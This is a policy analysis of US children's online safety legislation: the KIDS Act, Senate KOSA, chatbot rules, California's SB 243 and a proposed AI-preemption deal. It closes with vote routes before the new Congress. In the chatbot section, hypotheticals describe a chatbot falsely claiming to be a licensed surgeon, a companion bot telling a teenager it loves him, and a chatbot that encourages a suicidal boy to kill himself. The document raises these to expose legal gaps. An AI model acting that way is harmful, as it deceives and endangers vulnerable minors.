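The rules on licenses, disclosure and hotlines have no exception for reasonable effort. If a student asked a chatbot to help her rehearse a play and it answered, in character, that it was a licensed surgeon, the company would technically have broken the law. The FTC would be unlikely to sue over that, but companies can't fully control what their chatbots write, and some would probably block such role-play. Under the rules on breaks and the three harms, a company with sensible policies could still comply despite an occasional failure.

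Suppose a 15-year-old boy downloads a companion app and gives his real age. When he first opens it, the app has to tell him in plain language that he is talking to an AI system. He then picks a character that calls itself a therapist. The character is probably lawful as long as it doesn't claim to have a license, although an enforcer could argue that some job titles imply one.

If a user asks whether a chatbot therapist is real, the app must disclose again that it is not. This duty does not extend to questions about whether the chatbot loves the user, and the chatbot may answer yes to those.

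Later he writes that he hates himself and has been cutting his arms. The hotline rule covers prompts about "suicide or suicidal ideation," so self-harm without a wish to die may not trigger it. When he then writes that he wants to die, the company must tell him how to reach a crisis line. The bill requires nothing more at that point, so the company need not end the conversation, have a person look at it or tell his parents.

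Suicide is also missing from the harms that the company's policies must address. A chatbot that gave the boy a hotline number and then encouraged him to kill himself would break none of the five rules. This is the most serious gap in the chatbot rules. His family might still have a claim under state product liability law, which the KIDS Act preserves, but only after he had been harmed.

If he is still typing at 10 p.m., the chatbot should advise him to take a break. He can ignore the advice, and the bill doesn't clearly require the chatbot to repeat it at 1 a.m. If he had stopped for dinner, the company could say the conversation was not "continuous and uninterrupted" and start counting again.

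The conversation might also turn sexual. A sexual story told in text might not be one of the federal crimes that the bill counts as sexual exploitation, so the company's policies might not have to address it. A smaller omission is that the list of drugs leaves out cannabis, which the list for social media platforms includes.

Under COPPA 2.0, the boy could ask the company the next morning what it had kept from the conversation and have it deleted. The company could not use his messages to build a profile for advertisers. But if he had asked about acne, an ad for acne cream directly below the answer might still be allowed as a response to his request.

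A different boy might have the same conversation with an AI character inside a social media app. The bill doesn't treat a company as a chatbot provider merely because its service includes a chat function "incidental" to its main purpose. This is sensible for a shoe shop with an automated help window, but a large platform could argue that its AI characters are incidental to sharing photos and videos, even if millions of teenagers talk to them.

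### The Senate's chatbot bills and California's law

The Senate's CHATBOT Act would involve parents much earlier. According to Cruz's description, which the Senate Commerce Committee published after approving the bill in August, a teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account. The account would start with the most protective design settings. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer a suicidal teenager to crisis services and notify the parents if the teenager's account was linked to a family account.

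Under that bill, the boy's parents might have learned of his message the same night. This could save a life, but it could also keep some teenagers from writing such a message. A boy who is afraid of his father might tell the chatbot less, or give a false age to avoid the family account.

The committee also approved Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may store what a minor tells it.

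California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is closer to the House approach but stricter in several places. It applies to companion chatbots, which are chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The KIDS Act would leave these stronger protections in force, so the boy would have stronger rights in Los Angeles than in a state with no chatbot law.

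### Four age limits

The package sets age cutoffs at 13, 14, 17 and 18. The table shows how they apply to two high school students whose ages the companies know.

| Rule | Applies to users | 16-year-old | 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents can change social media settings | Under 13 | No | No |
| A parent must consent to data collection | Under 14 | No, she consents herself | No, she consents herself |
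| Protective settings on social media | Under 17 | Yes | No |
| Ban on market research | Under 17 | Yes | No |
| Limits on game chat that only a parent can loosen | Under 17 | Yes | No |
| Chatbot disclosures, hotline details and breaks | Under 17 | Yes | No |
| Ban on targeted advertising; limits on data | Under 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of brokers that sell the user's data | Under 18 | Yes | Yes |
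| Age checks on pornography sites | Under 18 | Site must block her | Site must block her |

At 17, a girl would lose every protection in the package that concerns how an app behaves toward her but keep those for her data. A chatbot company would no longer have to give her a crisis number, but a shoe company still could not target her with ads based on her browsing. The only apparent reason is that different members wrote the measures separately. Raising the age limit for the chatbot protections to 18 would be simple, and companies would already have to identify 17-year-olds to comply with the advertising ban.

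The age cutoffs at 13 and 14 create a similar mismatch for a 13-year-old. His parents would have to consent before a social media app collected his data, but he could then loosen the app's safety settings, including who can message him, and they could not reverse the change.

### Studies and education programs

The rest of the package is research and education, much of it assigned to the FTC. Within a year of enactment, the agency would report on how minors get fentanyl through social media and publish guidance on chatbots for families and schools. Within three years, it would report on minors' social media use and its mental health effects, on how well the industry's safety tools work, and on how app stores check apps aimed at children. It would also run a national online safety campaign and study whether parents could give consent once for several related services. The Government Accountability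 Office would examine the privacy and mental health of teenagers who use financial apps. The Commerce Department's partnership would report every two years on risks, benefits and safeguards, and would close after five years. In the most ambitious project, the National Institutes of Health would follow minors for four years to see how chatbots affect loneliness, depression, self-harm and social skills. Its report would be due within four years of enactment, which leaves no time to recruit participants or analyze results.

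## Blackburn's plan to put the Senate bill into a federal AI law

Blackburn and Blumenthal could refuse the House bill, but that wouldn't make the House accept a duty of care. In 2026 Blackburn looked for something the White House and much of the technology industry wanted enough to accept a duty of care in exchange. They wanted AI preemption, a federal law limiting how states can regulate artificial intelligence.

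Under her plan, Congress would pass AI preemption with Senate KOSA and two other bills. The NO FAKES Act would protect people from unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, more responsible for checking users' ages and getting a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app. These bills have little in common, but KOSA had stalled in the House, and AI preemption had failed badly in the Senate a year earlier.

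### From a 99-to-1 defeat to an offer

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium. Cantwell recalled in June 2026 that she and Blackburn had worked quickly to scrap it, Casper reported.

Governors, consumer advocates and child safety groups had warned that the moratorium would wipe out state protections before Congress passed federal ones, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Blackburn's 2026 plan would override state laws and enact federal protections at the same time. Her change of position is therefore smaller than it appears, although how much smaller depends on how many state laws the plan would override.

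President Trump meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Within days, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law.

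In March 2026 Blackburn drafted an AI bill, and on March 20 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." By June the two sides were negotiating. On June 10, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was discussing the trade with key senators and that Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text.

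White House officials also met children's safety groups that week to discuss KOSA and the app store bill. Some came from offices connected to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the first lady, Melania Trump. The officials reportedly expressed support for both bills, but a White House official told reporters that the administration had no formal position, according to Biometric Update.

Later accounts made the arrangement sound firmer. In June, *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, called it Blackburn's "deal with the White House" and reported that she would soon introduce it. It also noted that the White House had still not taken a public position. It is safer to call the arrangement an offer under negotiation, especially since child safety groups were still waiting to see the wording on state laws.

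### Which state laws would give way

Blackburn's office described the preemption language in June as "subject-matter based," in Biometric Update's words, meaning that the package would displace state AI laws only in the areas it covered. Blackburn also said the preemption would affect only matters related to the child safety bills, according to The Daily Signal.

Stan described a much broader measure, a three-year block on state AI regulation. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) attributes a three-year block to a different proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Stan may have combined the two proposals, which would affect very different laws.

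The table shows how each would probably apply. The left-hand column of effects is based on the description from Blackburn's office, and the final wording could change any of those effects.

| State law | Preemption by subject, as Blackburn's office described it | Three-year block in the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI copies of a person's voice or face | Probably displaced | Probably kept |
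| Safeguards for minors who use chatbots, such as California's | At risk if the package covers chatbots | Probably kept |
| Safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models | Probably kept | Probably displaced |
| A broad AI law, such as the one Connecticut passed in 2026 | Displaced where it overlaps with the package | Displaced where it regulates model development |

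In June some child safety groups wanted Blackburn to add the GUARD Act, which protects minors from chatbots, and age checks for pornography sites. Each addition would give children another federal protection, but because the package would preempt state laws by subject, states might lose their own laws on that subject. California's chatbot law, for example, would be more likely to survive if the package left chatbots out.

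Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, favors almost the opposite division of authority. At a conference on December 1, he argued that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Blackburn's narrow version would have federal law take over some of the subjects Fiefia wanted to leave to the states. It would leave states free to regulate the developers of powerful models, which is what many AI companies most want to stop.

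The White House's March framework also said that states should keep their traditional powers to protect children. A package that displaced state child safety laws would be hard to reconcile with that position unless it let states go further than the federal rules.

Senate KOSA lets states provide stronger protection, but a separate AI clause could undermine that. Recommendation systems generally use AI, so a company might argue that a state law on addictive feeds is an AI law on a subject the package covers. The AI clause would then displace a state law that KOSA's clause preserves. The drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence that gives KOSA's clause priority, much as section 704 of the KIDS Act gives its protection for lawsuits priority over the general rule on conflicts.

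### What each side would get

Blackburn's plan appeals to the White House mainly because it would produce a statute. The administration already had the executive order, the March framework, and a proposal from the FTC. On July 1, 2026, the agency voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A federal statute would avoid most of that dispute, because Congress plainly has the power to override state laws on interstate business.

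The technology industry argues for federal preemption on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost entirely through taxes on the growth from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on Blackburn's plan, because preemption limited to children's safety and digital copies would leave most state AI regulation in place.

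CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on December 1 that some states require companies to verify ages while restricting how they collect or keep the information needed to do it, which is a better example for Blackburn's purposes. A single national rule could remove that conflict. But CCIA opposed KOSA before the August committee session, so its members would have to accept a duty of care they dislike to get that rule.

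The bargain would affect companies differently. A company that develops AI models but runs no social network would give up little, but would also gain little from the narrow version. Apple supports KOSA, but the app store bill would give it new responsibilities. Meta would face the duty of care but might welcome the rest, which is consistent with reports that it dropped its opposition to the Senate bill in June.

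Blackburn's plan would get the duty of care into law before she leaves the Senate. It seems to rely on the president to persuade the House. House leaders had ignored a 91-to-3 Senate vote, but they might find it harder to refuse a Republican president who wanted AI preemption and would accept a duty of care to get it. In June, however, House Energy and Commerce Committee staff were working on the KIDS Act without a duty of care. If House leaders expected White House support for their own bill in exchange for helping with AI preemption later, as Zweifel-Keegan suggested, they had no reason to accept the duty of care as well.

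### Objections to the exchange

Child safety groups had the most to gain from the package, but some withheld their endorsement in June until they could read it. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told The Daily Signal that the preemption language would "make or break the deal." He said some White House officials wanted to override as many state laws as possible, and that his group would oppose a bill that displaced more than it protected. Cochrane would accept preemption that extended no further than the federal protections in the same bill, which was roughly what Blackburn's office was promising.

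Another advocate, who had worked on KOSA, feared that the package would override state child safety laws and saw Meta's reported change of position as a warning. The change is a reason to read the text closely, but it isn't good evidence that the duty of care is weak, because Meta also wanted other parts of the package.

On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a broader form of AI preemption, the three-year block in the House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." The letter was not about Blackburn's package, but the same warning would apply to any clause with unclear boundaries. Companies could sue over whether a state law covered the same subject as the federal one, and the state law might have no effect while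 the case continued.

Even without a preemption statute, the White House opposed a state AI transparency bill from Fiefia, who signed the letter. In February it wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in that chamber. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for widely used chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach. Fiefia intends to bring it back in 2027.

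Free speech groups objected to the exchange when Axios reported it, according to Stan. The ACLU opposes both versions of KOSA, so it would gain nothing from the addition of AI preemption. The app store bill would also make the age verification problem worse. Senate KOSA provides that platforms don't have to verify ages, but a package with both bills would have app stores check them instead.

That would solve one of KOSA's problems. If an app store told a video app that a new user was 14, the app would have actual knowledge that she was a minor, whatever birth date she typed in, and she would get the protective settings from the first day. But app stores would need some way to establish which users are adults, so the check would affect people who have never opened a children's app. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reported that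 the Center for Democracy & Technology, in a letter to the Senate committee before its August session, urged Congress to instead limit the data that companies collect.

Some supporters of AI preemption disliked the package too. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said in June that combining the issues "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each." Johnson wanted Congress to pass AI preemption alone and keep working on the other bills, but the 99-to-1 vote suggests that preemption won't pass unless it is combined with something else. The vote probably overstates the opposition, because senators who favored some limit on state laws may have abandoned a ten-year moratorium once it was clearly going to lose.

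Democrats' objections matter most because Republicans need Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate. On June 26 Cantwell said of the package that "nobody on the committee knows" what it would contain, and that KOSA didn't need to be tied to "bad AI policy." She supported the duty of care, but to get it under the plan she would have to accept the kind of measure she had fought when she helped to kill the 2025 moratorium.

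### The committee session in August

The Senate Commerce Committee took up KOSA as a standalone bill on August 5. Members approved it, with Blackburn's substitute text, by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn told her colleagues that the bill had 75 cosponsors, Broadband Breakfast reported. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have required platforms to report each year on the mental health advertisements they run as a public service.

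The committee approved three other bills that day on children and AI, covering parental controls for chatbots, the personal data that chatbots keep about minors, and toys with AI inside them. None was part of a trade for AI preemption. The committee was evidently willing to advance some AI rules for children without such a trade, though committee approval is much easier to win than a floor vote.

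The larger AI package was not on the August 5 markup agenda. Conservative Ladies of America, which opposes KOSA, reported in *Five Kids Safety Bills Hit the Senate Markup Table August 5* that negotiators had failed to finish the package in time and had postponed it until after the August recess. The group also said that Cruz, rather than Blackburn, had been negotiating with the White House and Senate Democrats for months. An advocacy newsletter is weak evidence about private talks, and both senators may have been involved, since Cruz's committee handles KOSA.

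Taking KOSA out of the talks had an advantage because the committee's vote had cleared the way for the full Senate to consider the bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The majority leader, John Thune, largely controls floor time.

### From September to early December

Congress returned from the recess under growing pressure to pass AI legislation. On September 16, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but warned that doing so might take time. Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA without waiting for a larger AI bill.

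On September 30 he asked the Senate to pass S. 1748 by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul objected, repeating his earlier argument that the duty of care would restrict lawful speech, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

Paul's objection blocked only the fastest way to pass the bill. Blumenthal probably expected it, because Paul had voted against KOSA in 2024, but the attempt put the dispute on the record before the elections. A few hours later the Senate recessed until November 9, and Blumenthal urged his colleagues to pass the bill as soon as they returned.

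Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 3 in support of Senate KOSA. The attorneys general of Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the group, Biometric Update reported. They argued that Meta's settlement couldn't protect children on other companies' platforms. Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother whose 11-year-old daughter died by suicide in 2021, had made the same argument a month earlier. Rodriguez, who attributes the death to social media and is suing Meta and Snap, considers the duty of care a critical part of the bill.

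The letter helps KOSA more than it helps Blackburn's package. The attorneys general praised KOSA partly because it would let states pass and enforce stronger protections. If an AI clause took away part of that power, some of them might withdraw their support, and Tennessee's attorney general would have to choose between the position in the letter and a plan backed by the state's next governor.

That day's elections changed the bargaining more than the letter did. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56-to-44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues, and will take control of both chambers on January 3. Before the elections, Democrats who wanted a duty of care but disliked AI preemption had to consider whether Blackburn's package was their best chance to get one. Now they can wait a few weeks and try without her conditions.

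Blumenthal made this point in an interview before Thanksgiving. He still hoped to pass KOSA in 2026, "possibly as part of another measure," but said Democrats would have more control over its contents in the next Congress, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). He didn't specify which measure, so he neither ruled out nor endorsed using the AI package.

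The industry has the opposite incentive, because its prospects in the House have also worsened. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most powerful systems. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would not override state protections for minors.

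On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn this ban into a federal floor. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If House Democrats adopt her approach in January, companies will have little hope of the broad AI preemption they wanted. This prospect makes a deal before January 3 more valuable to companies and gives Democrats less reason to agree to one.

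The package had not become law by the end of November. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast listed an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws. The next day, Connecticut Public reported that the full Senate had not voted on Senate KOSA and that the two chambers' versions still differed. The KIDS Act, which the House had sent to the Senate five months earlier, was therefore no closer to agreement.

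### The votes each route needs

A simple majority can pass most bills in the Senate, but ending debate to reach that vote takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill by filibustering it. Republicans have a majority but fewer than 60 seats. In November they still couldn't pass a voter identification bill that the House had approved in February, even though the president wanted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Voter ID Laws Win Big In Midterms Despite Blue Wave* (2026).

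The table lists the routes left before this Congress ends. Each also needs the president's signature or a veto override.

| Route | Votes in the Senate | Votes in the House | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate passes the KIDS Act unchanged | 60 to end debate, then a majority | None, since the House has passed it | The sponsors of Senate KOSA reject it |
| The Senate passes its own KOSA and the House accepts it | 60 to end debate, then a majority | A majority, or two-thirds under suspension of the rules | House leaders oppose the duty of care |
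| The chambers negotiate a compromise | 60 to end debate, then a majority | A majority, or two-thirds under suspension | Little time remains |
| Congress passes Blackburn's AI package | 60 to end debate, then a majority | A majority, or two-thirds under suspension | Democrats oppose AI preemption, and House leaders oppose the duty of care |
| Congress adds KOSA to a defense or spending bill | 60 to end debate on the whole bill, then a majority | A majority, or two-thirds under suspension | Negotiators in both chambers have to agree to include it |

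#### The House bill

On June 22, the day of the House agreement, Blumenthal ruled out passing the KIDS Act unchanged, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). That option would take the fewest steps.

The vote count makes his threat credible. Blackburn claimed 75 cosponsors in August, so with her, 76 senators had backed the Senate version. Ending debate on the House bill takes 60 votes, so even if the other 24 senators all voted yes, 36 of the 76 would have to join them. Some probably would, because a cosponsor can prefer one bill and settle for another. But senators outside the 76 who object to KOSA on free speech grounds may not want the House version either.

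In June, Blumenthal worried that Cruz might prefer the House text. Cruz had spoken on the Senate floor the day before in favor of KOSA and COPPA 2.0. His committee then approved the Senate version of KOSA, so he now seems less likely to favor the House text, although he could still help arrange a compromise.

#### The Senate bill

Senate KOSA, by contrast, has enough votes but little time. Its 76 supporters would be more than enough to end debate, but Paul could still slow the bill down by objecting. In 2024, when KOSA had overwhelming support, five days passed between the vote to end debate and the vote on the bill. On November 30, the Senate had three working weeks left in the year and still had to fund the government.

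This may explain why Thune had not brought a bill he cosponsored to the floor. Spending several days on it would achieve little if House leaders then ignored it, as they had two years earlier.

House members can sometimes force a vote against their leaders' wishes with a discharge petition, which requires 218 signatures. But a bill generally has to spend 30 legislative days in committee first, so a petition would come too late for a Senate bill that arrived in December.

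If the House instead wanted to negotiate, the two chambers could appoint a conference committee to write a single text, or leaders could agree on one privately. Either way, both chambers would have to pass the text, and it could face another filibuster in the Senate. Members could do this in three weeks only if they had already worked out most of a compromise.

#### The AI package

Blackburn's package would need Democratic votes in the Senate, where Cantwell had already criticized the idea, and a majority in the House, where Republican leaders opposed the duty of care, a central part of the package. Those leaders might accept the duty if the president pressed them, but each concession to Democrats on AI preemption would make the package less valuable to the White House and the industry. If negotiators allowed every stricter state law to survive, for example, companies would still have to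 follow each state's rules and would also have to meet KOSA's duty of care.

Broader preemption would also lose votes. It might win over more companies and House Republicans, but it would confirm the fears of Cochrane and other conservatives who had asked for narrow limits. It would probably also lose the support of Democrats who cosponsored KOSA.

#### A bill that must pass

KOSA would have a better chance of passing as part of a bill that Congress can't easily reject. A senator who opposes KOSA might still vote for a defense bill that contains it. Congress has passed a defense policy bill every year for decades, and some senators hope to add online safety measures to this year's.

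The Senate's draft of the defense bill already includes one such measure, a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the measure is part of a manager's amendment, a collection of changes that the defense bill's managers put forward together. Its inclusion shows that the defense bill can carry rules for online platforms, but the measure is separate from KOSA and much narrower.

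Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the defense bill would be "as challenging" as any he had seen. Members are trying to attach restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and both Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support those restrictions. KOSA doesn't have that kind of agreement. House negotiators could insist on removing the duty of care before accepting the bill, or offer the House version instead.

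Government funding runs out after December 11, so Congress also has to pass a spending bill. KOSA's supporters tried to add the bill to a spending package in December 2024, but negotiators left it out. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, wants to extend funding only until February. Congress would then need another spending bill soon after Democrats take over, which gives KOSA's Democratic supporters one more reason to wait.

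#### After January 3

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors can reuse the negotiated wording in new bills, but the KIDS Act would need another House vote, and Senate KOSA would have to go through committee again.

Blackburn could take part only briefly. She plans to keep her Senate seat until she becomes governor so that she can appoint her own replacement, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth not being considered for Blackburn’s Tennessee Senate seat, AP source says*. In *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*, Motycka expects her to resign just before her inauguration on January 16. She would have time to reintroduce KOSA, but after she left, Blumenthal would need another Republican partner to help pass it.

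Senate Democrats will have 56 seats, so even if they all vote to end debate, they will need at least four Republicans to join them. Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, reported in November that Democrats had promised to abolish the filibuster. KOSA probably doesn't depend on that, because it already has far more than four Republican supporters. Its obstacle has been the House, where 104 Democrats voted for the KIDS Act in June and 85 voted against it. The new Democratic leaders would have to decide whether to insist on a duty of care that many of their members were willing to do without.
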